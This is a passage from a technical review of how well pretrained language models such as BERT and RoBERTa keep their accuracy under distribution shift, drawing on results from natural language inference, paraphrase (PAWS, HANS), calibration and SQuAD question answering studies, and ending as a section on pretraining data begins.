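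The same holds for the whole collection. Williams and colleagues trained on five genres and tested on five others, including letters, nonfiction books and the report on the 9/11 attacks.

The sum-of-vectors model scored 64.8% on the familiar genres and 64.5% on the new ones. An LSTM scored 66.9% on both, and ESIM scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. ESIM also runs LSTMs over word vectors, but adds an attention step that matches the words of one sentence with those of the other.

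MultiNLI's design probably explains why genre matters so little. Only the premises come from the ten genres. Paid workers wrote all the hypotheses under similar instructions, so the writing habits that give models shortcuts carry over across genres. For example, nearly half of the pairs that contain a negation are contradictions. Williams and colleagues expected the mismatch between genres to become clearer once models fit the training genres better. RoBERTa fits them much better and still shows almost no gap, at least on the genres that Hendrycks and colleagues chose.

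### From one inference dataset to another

Changing the dataset is a stronger test. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) takes its premises from image captions, so it consists mostly of short, concrete descriptions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested each on both in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*.

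BiLSTM-max and HBMP encode the two sentences separately. ESIM and KIM use attention between the sentences, and KIM also draws on WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words. A fifth model adds ELMo's pretrained, context-dependent word vectors to ESIM, and the sixth is BERT Base. Brackets show the change from the ID score, and the last column averages the two losses.

| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | Mean loss |
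|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 (−30.4) | 73.1 | 63.8 (−9.3) | 19.9 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 (−30.3) | 73.2 | 65.3 (−7.9) | 19.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 (−28.8) | 76.8 | 66.4 (−10.4) | 19.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 (−26.9) | 77.3 | 68.5 (−8.8) | 17.9 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 (−24.4) | 80.2 | 69.1 (−11.1) | 17.8 |
| BERT Base | 90.4 | 75.5 (−14.9) | 84.0 | 80.4 (−3.6) | 9.3 |

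BERT's mean drop in performance is about half that of any other model. It leads ESIM by only 2.4 points on SNLI itself, but by 16.3 after the shift to MultiNLI.

These results also help with the problem of joint encoding. ESIM can compare the two sentences word by word, yet it loses almost as much as BiLSTM-max, which cannot. So direct comparison without pretraining gives little protection here. Adding pretrained contextual word vectors gives little more, since ESIM with ELMo loses nearly the same amount on average as KIM.

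BERT differs from ESIM in both architecture and pretraining, but its architecture alone gives no advantage. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT Base on MultiNLI from random weights. It reached 67.9% on an in-distribution test, compared with 84.5% for pretrained BERT and 78.1% for ESIM.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that training on several genres helps, because models lose less when they train on MultiNLI and are tested on SNLI than the other way round. The target drops do not support this. BERT trained on SNLI scores 8.5 points below BERT trained on MultiNLI when both are tested on MultiNLI, while BERT trained on MultiNLI scores 10 points below BERT trained on SNLI when both are tested on SNLI. ESIM's target drops are 17.6 and 21.6 points. Models appear to lose less after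 training on MultiNLI because SNLI is an easier test, which partly hides the loss.

How much the older models lose also depends on implementation details. Williams and colleagues' LSTM dropped from 66.9% on MultiNLI to 50.8% on SNLI, a loss of 16 points, while the similar BiLSTM-max lost 9.

### When the labels mean something else

BERT's advantage almost disappears on a third dataset, SICK, which contains about 10,000 sentence pairs generated automatically from captions. After training on SNLI, BERT scored 56.9% on SICK and the other five models scored between 53.1% and 56.7%. After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 55.0% and BiLSTM-max 54.1%. Training on both datasets raised BERT's score only to 59.1%.

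Much of this may be label shift, a change in what the correct label is. Williams and colleagues discuss two sentences about a sinking boat that differ only in whether the ocean is the Pacific or the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. SNLI's instructions encourage people to assume a single scene, whereas SICK's definition of contradiction is closer to strict logic. BERT made one of its SICK errors on a pair of sentences about a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a gravel road. It predicted contradiction, which would be reasonable under SNLI's convention, but SICK's label is neutral.

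Other errors can't be blamed on the labels. For example, BERT classified "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral, although they contradict each other. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list only a few randomly chosen errors, so we can't tell how many of BERT's failures come from the labels rather than the model.

### Accuracy and confidence on shifted pairs

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, also trained models on SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI. For paraphrase, they trained on Quora questions and tested on pairs of tweets. They averaged five training runs per model. Their older models were ESIM and decomposable attention, the latter a small network that matches words between the two sentences.

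They also measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 of them are correct. Desai and Durrett sorted the predictions into ten bins and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_k (b_k / n) · |acc(k) − conf(k)|

Here b_k is the number of predictions in bin k, n is the total number, and acc(k) and conf(k) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A model with 90% confidence in every answer and 80% accuracy has an ECE of 10 points.

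| Model | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | MultiNLI ECE | Quora accuracy | Twitter accuracy | Twitter ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.6 | 57.1 | 8.8 | 85.9 | 83.4 | 9.8 |
| ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 12.8 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 8.4 |
| BERT Base | 90.0 | 73.5 | 7.0 | 90.3 | 87.6 | 8.5 |
| RoBERTa Base | 91.2 | 78.8 | 3.6 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 9.6 |

The inference results agree closely with those of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. Both older models lose about 27 points, while BERT loses 16.5 and RoBERTa 12.4. RoBERTa also remains fairly well calibrated, with an ECE less than a third of ESIM's. This calibration advantage appears only after the shift. On SNLI, decomposable attention has an ECE of 1.0, lower than BERT's 2.5.

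Neither benefit holds for paraphrase. RoBERTa loses the most accuracy from Quora to Twitter, at 4.4 points, and decomposable attention loses the least, at 2.5. The pretrained models are still the most accurate on Twitter, but their lead is about what one would expect from their Quora scores. All four models have an ECE between 8 and 10 points on Twitter.

The Twitter test may be too insensitive to distinguish models well. In Chen and colleagues' version of the data, a bag-of-words model trained on the tweets themselves reached 84.3% accuracy but an F1 score of only 50.4 for finding paraphrases. These two figures imply that at most 24% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would get at least 76% accuracy. BERT trained on the tweets got 90.0%, at most about 14 points more than this useless model.

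Desai and Durrett tried two ways to improve the confidence values. One was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident. Temperature scaling roughly halved BERT's ECE on MultiNLI, from 7.0 to 3.6, but only reduced it from 8.5 to 7.2 on Twitter. The best constant for BERT was 1.34 on Quora and 2.91 on Twitter, so a developer who could tune only on Quora data would correct too little on Twitter.

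Label smoothing changes the training targets instead. For a task with three labels, the correct one gets a target probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, so training no longer pushes the model towards complete certainty. This lowered BERT's ECE to 3.7 on MultiNLI and 6.3 on Twitter, but raised it from 2.5 to 7.1 on SNLI. It also slightly raised RoBERTa's ECE on MultiNLI. Neither method makes the confidence values reliable on every new source.

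### PAWS: the same words in a different order

Models could do well on both Quora and Twitter by relying on shared words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests for this with pairs that have almost the same words but often different meanings, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". In the Quora data, only about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model trained on that data can learn to treat complete overlap as a sign of a paraphrase.

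The researchers generated new pairs with a program that labels each word of a question by type, such as adjective or place name. The program then swaps words of the same type and uses a language model to select natural-sounding results. People corrected or rejected awkward sentences, five raters judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The shift is artificial, although the program does not search for the weaknesses of any particular classifier.

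Zhang and colleagues first trained models on Quora pairs alone, then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data.

| Model | Quora test | PAWS, trained on Quora | PAWS, trained on Quora and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
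| BERT Base | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

When trained only on Quora, BERT is the best model on Quora but scores below the BiLSTM and ESIM on PAWS. Chen and colleagues replicated the failure, with accuracies of 32.9% for BERT and 28.2% for a bag-of-words model. The bag-of-words model's F1 score of 44.0 is exactly what it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase, since 28.2% of them are. Calling no pair a paraphrase would give 71.8% accuracy. BERT's much lower score shows that it had learned to rely on word overlap almost as completely as the bag-of-words model, which cannot represent word order beyond adjacent words.

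BERT can still learn the distinction. It reaches 85.0% when its training data includes PAWS pairs, while the bag-of-words model barely improves. DIIN, a convolutional network that compares short phrases across the two sentences, scores almost as high as BERT. It has about 590,000 parameters, compared with BERT's 100 million or more, and no pretrained encoder.

For a transformer, though, pretraining seems essential to this kind of learning. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, trained a small transformer on labelled PAWS pairs and tested it on others from the same dataset. It scored 50.0% when trained from random weights, 97.3% with ordinary pretraining, and 97.5% with pretraining on only the text of the PAWS training set. These are ID results, so they don't show how the network would perform without training on PAWS examples.

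### Rare counterexamples in the training data

Tu and colleagues offer an explanation for why pretraining helps on only some tests of this type. Besides PAWS, they used HANS, a constructed inference test in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis but often doesn't imply it. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists". Models trained on MultiNLI tend to answer that the hypothesis follows, because training pairs with high word overlap usually have that label.

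| Model | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | Quora (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |

On HANS, the models without pretraining do no better than random guessing, while RoBERTa reaches 74.1%. On PAWS, pretraining brings almost nothing.

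According to Tu and colleagues, pretrained models do well on HANS because they learn from rare counterexamples. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 resemble the difficult HANS cases: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, yet the hypothesis does not follow. To test this explanation, they removed increasing numbers of pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and after they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to random guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. The models therefore still had to learn the pattern from the training pairs, though pretraining had made them better at learning it from few examples.

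The number of training passes matters for the same reason. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levels off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth. Earlier researchers stopped sooner and reported 53.8% on HANS for the same model that reached 62.5% here. A developer who stops training when the ID score levels off would miss this improvement.

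The Quora data contains only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS type, and the PAWS pattern is harder to learn than the HANS one. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. A few hundred counterexamples are apparently enough for models to learn the HANS pattern but not the PAWS one.

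Training on related tasks at the same time helps a model learn more from the few counterexamples in its data. Adding inference data to the Quora training raised BERT's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data then lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. The inference data had therefore helped mainly by making the Quora counterexamples more useful.

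HANS and PAWS each isolate one shortcut, and Tu and colleagues caution that results on such tests may not extend to other shifts. They did not test whether rare examples also explain BERT's smaller performance drops between SNLI and MultiNLI. Even on PAWS, their best result, from RoBERTa with the additional tasks, was 51.7%, 20 points below the score for answering "not a paraphrase" every time.

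## How much do reading comprehension systems lose on new sources, and does higher accuracy explain the difference?

Reading comprehension systems lose only a point or two when they move from one news outlet to another, but they lose 14 to 17 points on average on Reddit posts and product reviews. Pretrained systems lose fewer points on these sources than older ones, but they also score higher on familiar text, and those higher scores predict most of the difference in losses.

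### CNN and the Daily Mail

Hendrycks and colleagues took their reading comprehension test from ReCoRD, which combines passages from CNN and Daily Mail articles with automatically generated questions. They trained each system on one outlet and tested it on both. DocQA is the only system without a pretrained encoder. Scores are exact match, with the change from the ID score in brackets. The last column averages the losses in both directions.

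| Model | CNN → CNN | CNN → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → CNN | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 39.0 | 29.7 (−9.3) | 30.8 | 36.9 (+6.2) | 1.6 |
| DistilBERT | 45.0 | 34.8 (−10.2) | 36.7 | 43.9 (+7.2) | 1.5 |
| BERT Base | 53.2 | 46.7 (−6.6) | 48.2 | 51.8 (+3.6) | 1.5 |
| BERT Large | 67.2 | 59.8 (−7.4) | 61.2 | 65.5 (+4.3) | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 72.2 (+0.7) | 73.0 | 73.0 (0.0) | −0.4 |

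Trained on CNN, DocQA scores 9.3 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, a loss of almost a quarter of its score. Training it on the Daily Mail instead raises its Daily Mail score by only 1.1 points, to 30.8%. The change of source therefore accounts for 1.1 points of the loss (the target drop), and the other 8.2 points come from the Daily Mail questions being harder for DocQA. The model trained on the Daily Mail scores 6.2 points higher on CNN than on the Daily Mail, but is still 2.1 points below the model trained on CNN.

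The same calculation for BERT Base gives a target drop of 1.5 points on the Daily Mail and a difference in difficulty of 5.0. BERT Base is 2.7 points more robust than DocQA on this shift when measured by the generalization gap, but slightly less robust when measured by the target drop. Its gap is smaller entirely because the difficulty increases less for BERT Base than for DocQA on the Daily Mail questions.

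The two outlets are about equally difficult for RoBERTa, and its target drop on the Daily Mail is 0.8 points. On CNN, the version trained on the Daily Mail scores 1.5 points higher than the version trained on CNN, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise.

Hendrycks and colleagues noted that scores depend mostly on the test set, and that larger transformers with more pretraining data can close the gap. But the gap that RoBERTa closes mainly reflects a difference in difficulty between the test sets. ReCoRD offers little evidence for or against robustness, because moving between two outlets that cover similar news hardly challenges any of the systems.

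### Four new test sets for SQuAD

A much larger experiment uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Its passages come from Wikipedia, paid workers wrote the questions, and every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the original procedure on four sources:

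| Source | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles not used in SQuAD's training or development data | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

They chose passages of the same length as SQuAD's and gave workers the same interface, instructions and time. For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered them independently. Apart from minor details, only the source of the text changes, whereas other comparisons between question answering datasets usually change the source, the style of question and the method of collection at once.

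The researchers then ran more than 100 systems that developers had submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard since 2016. They used the original weights and settings, so nobody could adjust a system to the new tests. The main score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "November 2014" and the system returns "in November 2014", two of its three words are correct (precision 2/3) and it has found both reference words (recall 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

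F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Exact match would give this answer no credit.

The new Wikipedia set serves as a control. Systems lost an average of only 1.5 points on it, so neither the repeated procedure nor years of tuning to the old test set can explain a large drop elsewhere. The average loss was 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Measured by exact match, the Amazon loss was 24.8 points.

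Three of the researchers also took the tests, after practising on 500 SQuAD questions each. They averaged 95.1 on SQuAD and lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, 0.1 on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. Amazon reviews were therefore barely harder for them than the new Wikipedia set.

| System | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon | Loss on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
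| BiDAF | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

BiDAF, from 2016, runs LSTMs over word vectors and uses attention to match the question with the passage. The second system adds ELMo's pretrained vectors to a similar network. XLNet-123 builds on XLNet, a pretrained transformer from 2019.

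### Why are Reddit and Amazon so much harder?

The human scores rule out the explanation that systems score lower because the new questions are ambiguous or unanswerable. Miller and colleagues also removed malformed questions and answers from the Amazon set by hand, which changed the systems' average score by less than 0.1 points.

They next tested whether the new sets contain more of the questions that systems already find difficult. Suppose a system scores 100 on questions about noun phrases and 75 on questions about places. If SQuAD has equal numbers of each, the system scores 87.5 overall. If 70% of the questions in a new set are about places, its expected score falls to 82.5 because of the mixture alone. For Reddit, a similar calculation based on answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the systems actually lost 14.0. A calculation based on differences in sentence structure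 between question and answer predicted a loss of 1.9 points.

The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each set by the reasoning they require. About 19% of the Amazon questions and 20% of the Reddit questions required world knowledge to connect different wordings, compared with 8% in SQuAD. This difference explained almost none of the losses either. However, the calculation assumes that each category of question is equally hard in every set. Questions about places, for example, may be easier in an encyclopedia than in a rambling post.

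There are no SQuAD-style training sets for Reddit or Amazon, so nobody can compute the target drop for them as for ReCoRD. A BERT model trained on Amazon questions might score 82 or 90 on the Amazon test. We can't infer the score from people's steady performance, because a text that is easy for people can still be hard for a neural network trained on similar text. Calderon and colleagues found that differences in difficulty accounted for most of the variation in question answering gaps. As on ReCoRD, the new source may also increase difficulty more for older systems than for BERT, which would explain part of BERT's smaller loss on Amazon.

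### The trend line

When Miller and colleagues plotted each system's SQuAD score against its Amazon score, the points lay close to a straight line:

F1 on Amazon ≈ 1.36 × F1 on SQuAD + constant

The slope means that a system that scores one point higher than another on SQuAD tends to score 1.36 points higher on Amazon, so its generalization gap tends to be 0.36 points smaller. The line accounts for 89% of the variation in Amazon scores (R² = 0.89). The slopes for the New York Times and Reddit are 1.02 and 1.19, so the gap tends to shrink by only 0.02 points on newspaper articles and 0.19 points on posts for each extra point on SQuAD.

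We can use the line to judge whether BERT is more robust than its accuracy would suggest. BiDAF loses 21.0 points on Amazon and BERT-Large loses 11.9, a difference of 9.1. But BERT-Large also scores 15.5 points higher on SQuAD, and the slope predicts that this gap would produce a difference in losses of 0.36 × 15.5 ≈ 5.6 points. That leaves 3.5 points unexplained by accuracy.

Those 3.5 points may partly result from fitting a straight line. F1 can't exceed 100, and points become harder to gain near the top. A system that improves from 50 to 55 removes a tenth of its shortfall, while one that improves from 90 to 95 removes half. A probit scale therefore stretches the ends of the range. It replaces each score, written as a fraction *p*, with Φ⁻¹(*p*), the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. On this scale, the step from 50 to 55 is 0.13 and the step from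 90 to 95 is 0.36.

The Amazon scores fit a line better after this conversion: R² rises from 0.89 to 0.94, and the slope becomes 0.95. Starting from BiDAF's two scores, that slope predicts an Amazon score of 79.6 for BERT-Large, which accounts for 7.9 of the 9.1 points. BERT-Large actually scores 80.8. The remaining 1.2 points are not much more than the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, since the 95% confidence interval for BERT-Large alone runs from 80.2 to 81.5.

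BiDAF with ELMo fits the same pattern. It scores 69.2 on Amazon, where the straight line through BiDAF's scores predicts 68.0. Reddit allows a closer comparison because the leaderboard also includes the self-attention version of BiDAF without ELMo, which Hendrycks's group called DocQA. Its F1 was 81.0 on SQuAD and 65.8 on Reddit. Adding ELMo raised F1 by 4.9 points on SQuAD and 6.8 on Reddit. The Reddit slope predicts a gain of 5.8, so pretrained contextual vectors moved the system mostly along the line.

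How much a system loses from SQuAD to Amazon depends on the measure used. The following figures compare three measures, all calculated from the published F1 scores. The middle column shows a system's shortfall from a perfect score on Amazon divided by its shortfall on SQuAD.

| System | Points lost | Growth of the shortfall | Loss on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 21.0 | × 1.9 | 0.59 |
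| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 16.7 | × 2.2 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large | 11.9 | × 2.6 | 0.58 |
| Humans | 3.0 | × 1.6 | 0.24 |

BERT-Large loses the fewest points of the three systems, but its shortfall from a perfect score grows by the largest factor, from 7.3 to 19.2 points. On the probit scale, all three systems lose almost the same amount. Humans lose clearly less than the systems on every measure. The scale doesn't matter to someone choosing a system for product reviews, because BERT-Large scores 80.8 on them and BiDAF scores 56.2.

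### How general is the line?

Later language models also follow a common line on these test sets. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna all fell on one line after fine-tuning on SQuAD, even though they had different pretraining texts and ranged from about 125 million to 7 billion parameters. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 350 question answering systems and reports a similar pattern for most of the fine-tuned ones. Both studies concentrate on pretrained models, so they can't show whether BiDAF and its contemporaries would fall on the same line.

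Developers can estimate such a line without labelled data from the new source. They fine-tune several models and measure how often each pair gives the same answer, first on familiar text and then on text from the new source. In many cases, the line through these agreement rates has nearly the same slope and intercept as the line through the accuracies, so developers can use it to predict a model's score on the new source from its known score on familiar text. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, these predictions were off by 3.6% on average for the Amazon questions, while three methods based on the models' confidence were off by 7% to 35%. The method works only if the models differ enough, which the researchers achieved by starting each model's final layer from different random weights.

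Some distribution shifts do not produce a linear trend, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of such trends, lists examples. Adversarial shifts are also less regular. Miller and colleagues tested the SQuAD systems on passages to which an attacker had added a misleading sentence. The attacker chose whichever of up to five sentences lowered each system's score most. Even on the probit scale, the linear fit had an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Amazon and Reddit.

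### Is accuracy a "flawed explanation"?

The trend line seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject as flawed the explanation that pretrained models are more robust simply because they are more accurate. They argue that higher accuracy does not directly translate into smaller generalization gaps. Their data include good counterexamples to that explanation, such as LSTM and BERT models that were almost equally accurate on IMDb but far apart on SST-2. In another, from ReCoRD, BERT Large scores 28 points higher than DocQA on CNN, but the two lose the same amount on average.

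These cases refute a strict rule that equal accuracy always means equal loss. The SQuAD results don't support such a rule either. Three systems scored 86.7 on SQuAD:

| System | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNET, an ensemble | 86.7 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| BERT-Independent | 86.7 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.7 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

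On Amazon, the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader scored more than 5 points below BERT-Independent and DNET, well outside the confidence intervals. BERT-Independent did no better than DNET on Amazon and did worse on Reddit. BERT compares better with the MARS ensemble from June 2018, a few months before BERT appeared. MARS scored 89.8 on SQuAD and 73.5 on Amazon, while a base-size BERT scored 90.9 and 77.1. The two slopes predict a BERT lead of 1.5 to 2 points on Amazon, but the actual lead is 3.6.

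Some exceptions have little to do with pretraining. The original XLNet entry scored 95.1 on SQuAD but only 84.4 on the New York Times, where XLNet-123 scored 92.8. Miller and colleagues suspected that differences in punctuation and special characters caused the drop, but standardizing these did not remove it. UnsupervisedQA had the smallest loss on Reddit, 4.9 points, because it scored only 54.7 on SQuAD. Its name suggests that it was not trained on SQuAD's labelled questions, in which case SQuAD was no more familiar to it than Reddit.

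The line therefore describes the average system well but doesn't reliably predict how any single system will do. It also doesn't show whether higher accuracy causes the smaller loss. Of the 23 systems trained only on SQuAD that scored above 90, at least 20 were pretrained transformers, so high accuracy almost always came with pretraining. Pretraining may improve how the network represents language, which would raise both the SQuAD score and the Amazon score. Accuracy would then predict the smaller loss very well, even though pretraining had caused both.

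A fairer test would fit the line through from-scratch models only and then check whether pretrained models score above it. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses this definition of effective robustness:

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

In that paper's image experiments, how far pretrained models scored above the line depended on the shift. They were barely above it on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet photo test, but some were far above it on a set of sketches. Miller and colleagues fitted a single line through all their SQuAD systems, including many BERT variants. Those variants pulled the line towards their own scores, so a pretrained system's distance from it probably understates any advantage over the older systems.

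The two research groups also studied different tasks. In inference, BERT had a small lead over ESIM on SNLI, and that lead grew far more after the shift to MultiNLI than the difference in SNLI accuracy would suggest. Reading comprehension has no equally clear case of a pretrained system doing much better on new sources than a from-scratch system with a matched score. Pretrained reading comprehension systems are mostly better on every source, with at most a small additional advantage on unfamiliar ones.

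### Training on several datasets

Other systems improved on fine-tuned BERT by training on more than SQuAD. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) report on a competition they organized with 18 question answering datasets in a common format. The ten teams could train their systems on six of the datasets, including SQuAD, and the organizers tested the systems on the other 12. The best system averaged an F1 of 72.5 on the held-out datasets, 10.7 points above the organizers' BERT baseline.

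Miller and colleagues managed to run five of the competing systems on their own test sets. The best was Delphi. It can be compared with SpanBERT, a BERT variant trained only on SQuAD's questions, because the two scored almost the same on SQuAD. The table includes another pair with nearly equal SQuAD scores.

| System | Labelled training data | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
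| Delphi | Six datasets | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD | 94.6 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT, whole-word version | Six datasets | 93.4 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| BERT-Large, tuned | SQuAD | 93.3 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 |

Delphi beats SpanBERT by 2.6 points on Reddit and 2.9 on Amazon. It scores higher on both sources than any system trained only on SQuAD, and it lies well above the trend line. On the probit scale, it loses 0.46 from SQuAD to Amazon, compared with 0.58 for SpanBERT. The whole-word BERT gains less from its five additional datasets, 1.8 points on Reddit and 0.4 on Amazon. Miller and colleagues conclude that many of the systems with more training data show little or no improvement in robustness, and they could not explain why Delphi is more robust. Delphi's developers also experimented with data augmentation and ways of sampling from the datasets, so the number of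 datasets may not be the main reason.

Judging Delphi by a line based on SQuAD is also problematic because SQuAD is only one of the six datasets Delphi trained on, and some of the others may be more similar to Reddit posts or product reviews. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes a similar problem with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP looked exceptionally robust when researchers used ImageNet as the only reference test, but the apparent advantage disappeared in an evaluation designed for models with different training data. Delphi's position above the line may likewise reflect broader training rather than a better ability to handle unfamiliar text. Even with its broader training, Delphi loses about 7 points on Amazon, more than twice as many as the human readers.

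## How much of the gain comes from the pretraining data?

The amount of pretraining text explains less of the gain than one might expect. When the test data resembles the labelled training data, a few dozen megabytes of text can bring most of the benefit, as long as the whole encoder is pretrained. On shifted data, more text helps in natural language inference and sentiment analysis, but in question answering the mix of sources seems to matter more. Even a lot of pretraining does little to keep a model from relying on a misleading pattern that runs through the labelled examples.

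The amount of pretraining text is easy to confuse with its variety, or with its coverage of the source on which the model is later tested. Suppose a developer wants BERT to do better on restaurant reviews. More encyclopedia articles would increase the amount of text, novels and forum posts would increase its variety, and restaurant reviews would increase its coverage. Large collections of web text usually increase all three at once.

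### RoBERTa and BERT Large

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for pretraining data on RoBERTa and BERT Large, which share an architecture. These are their mean losses from ID to OOD data, calculated from the published results:

| Test | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Sentence similarity | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.9 | 0.9 |
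| Inference across genres | −0.1 | −0.1 |

RoBERTa does better on the first three tests, although the reading comprehension gap mostly reflects how hard the two news outlets' questions are. The researchers conclude that more diverse data can improve robustness, but they describe the data as only "one of the largest differences" between the models.

RoBERTa differs from BERT in both its pretraining data and its training procedure. Its developers used about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that BERT's text was 76% Wikipedia and 24% books, while RoBERTa's was 90% web text. That web text included a large collection of news articles, which increased the coverage of news. RoBERTa's developers also dropped a task in which BERT had to predict whether one passage followed another, chose new words to mask on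 each pass, and used larger batches.

In the similarity data, RoBERTa's mean loss is about half of BERT Large's on both news (9 points against 17) and captions (2 against 5). This gives no sign that RoBERTa's advantage is greatest on news, as it should be if news coverage were the main cause. Beyond that, the comparison can't separate the possible causes.

### 840 billion tokens against 3 billion

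Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the amount of pretraining data cannot fully explain the gain. GloVe's training data contained roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT's roughly 3 billion, yet the GloVe LSTM lost almost twice as much accuracy as BERT Base between the two film review datasets.

The same comparison also weakens the case that variety or coverage explains the gain. GloVe was trained on more text, 840 billion tokens from a crawl of the web, which is more varied than Wikipedia and books and surely contains more reviews.

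GloVe transferred less of what the text contained because it carries over only word vectors. An LSTM that uses them still has to learn how words combine from the labelled reviews, whereas BERT starts fine-tuning with a pretrained encoder. BERT's architecture is not enough without pretraining, since BERT with random weights did worse than ESIM on ordinary inference data. ELMo's contextual vectors carry over more than GloVe's but still feed a network trained from scratch, and adding them to a SQuAD system mostly moved it along the trend line.

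The token counts therefore show that a huge amount of text is not enough on its own, but they don't show whether more text helps once the whole encoder is pretrained.

### Pretraining on the task's own text

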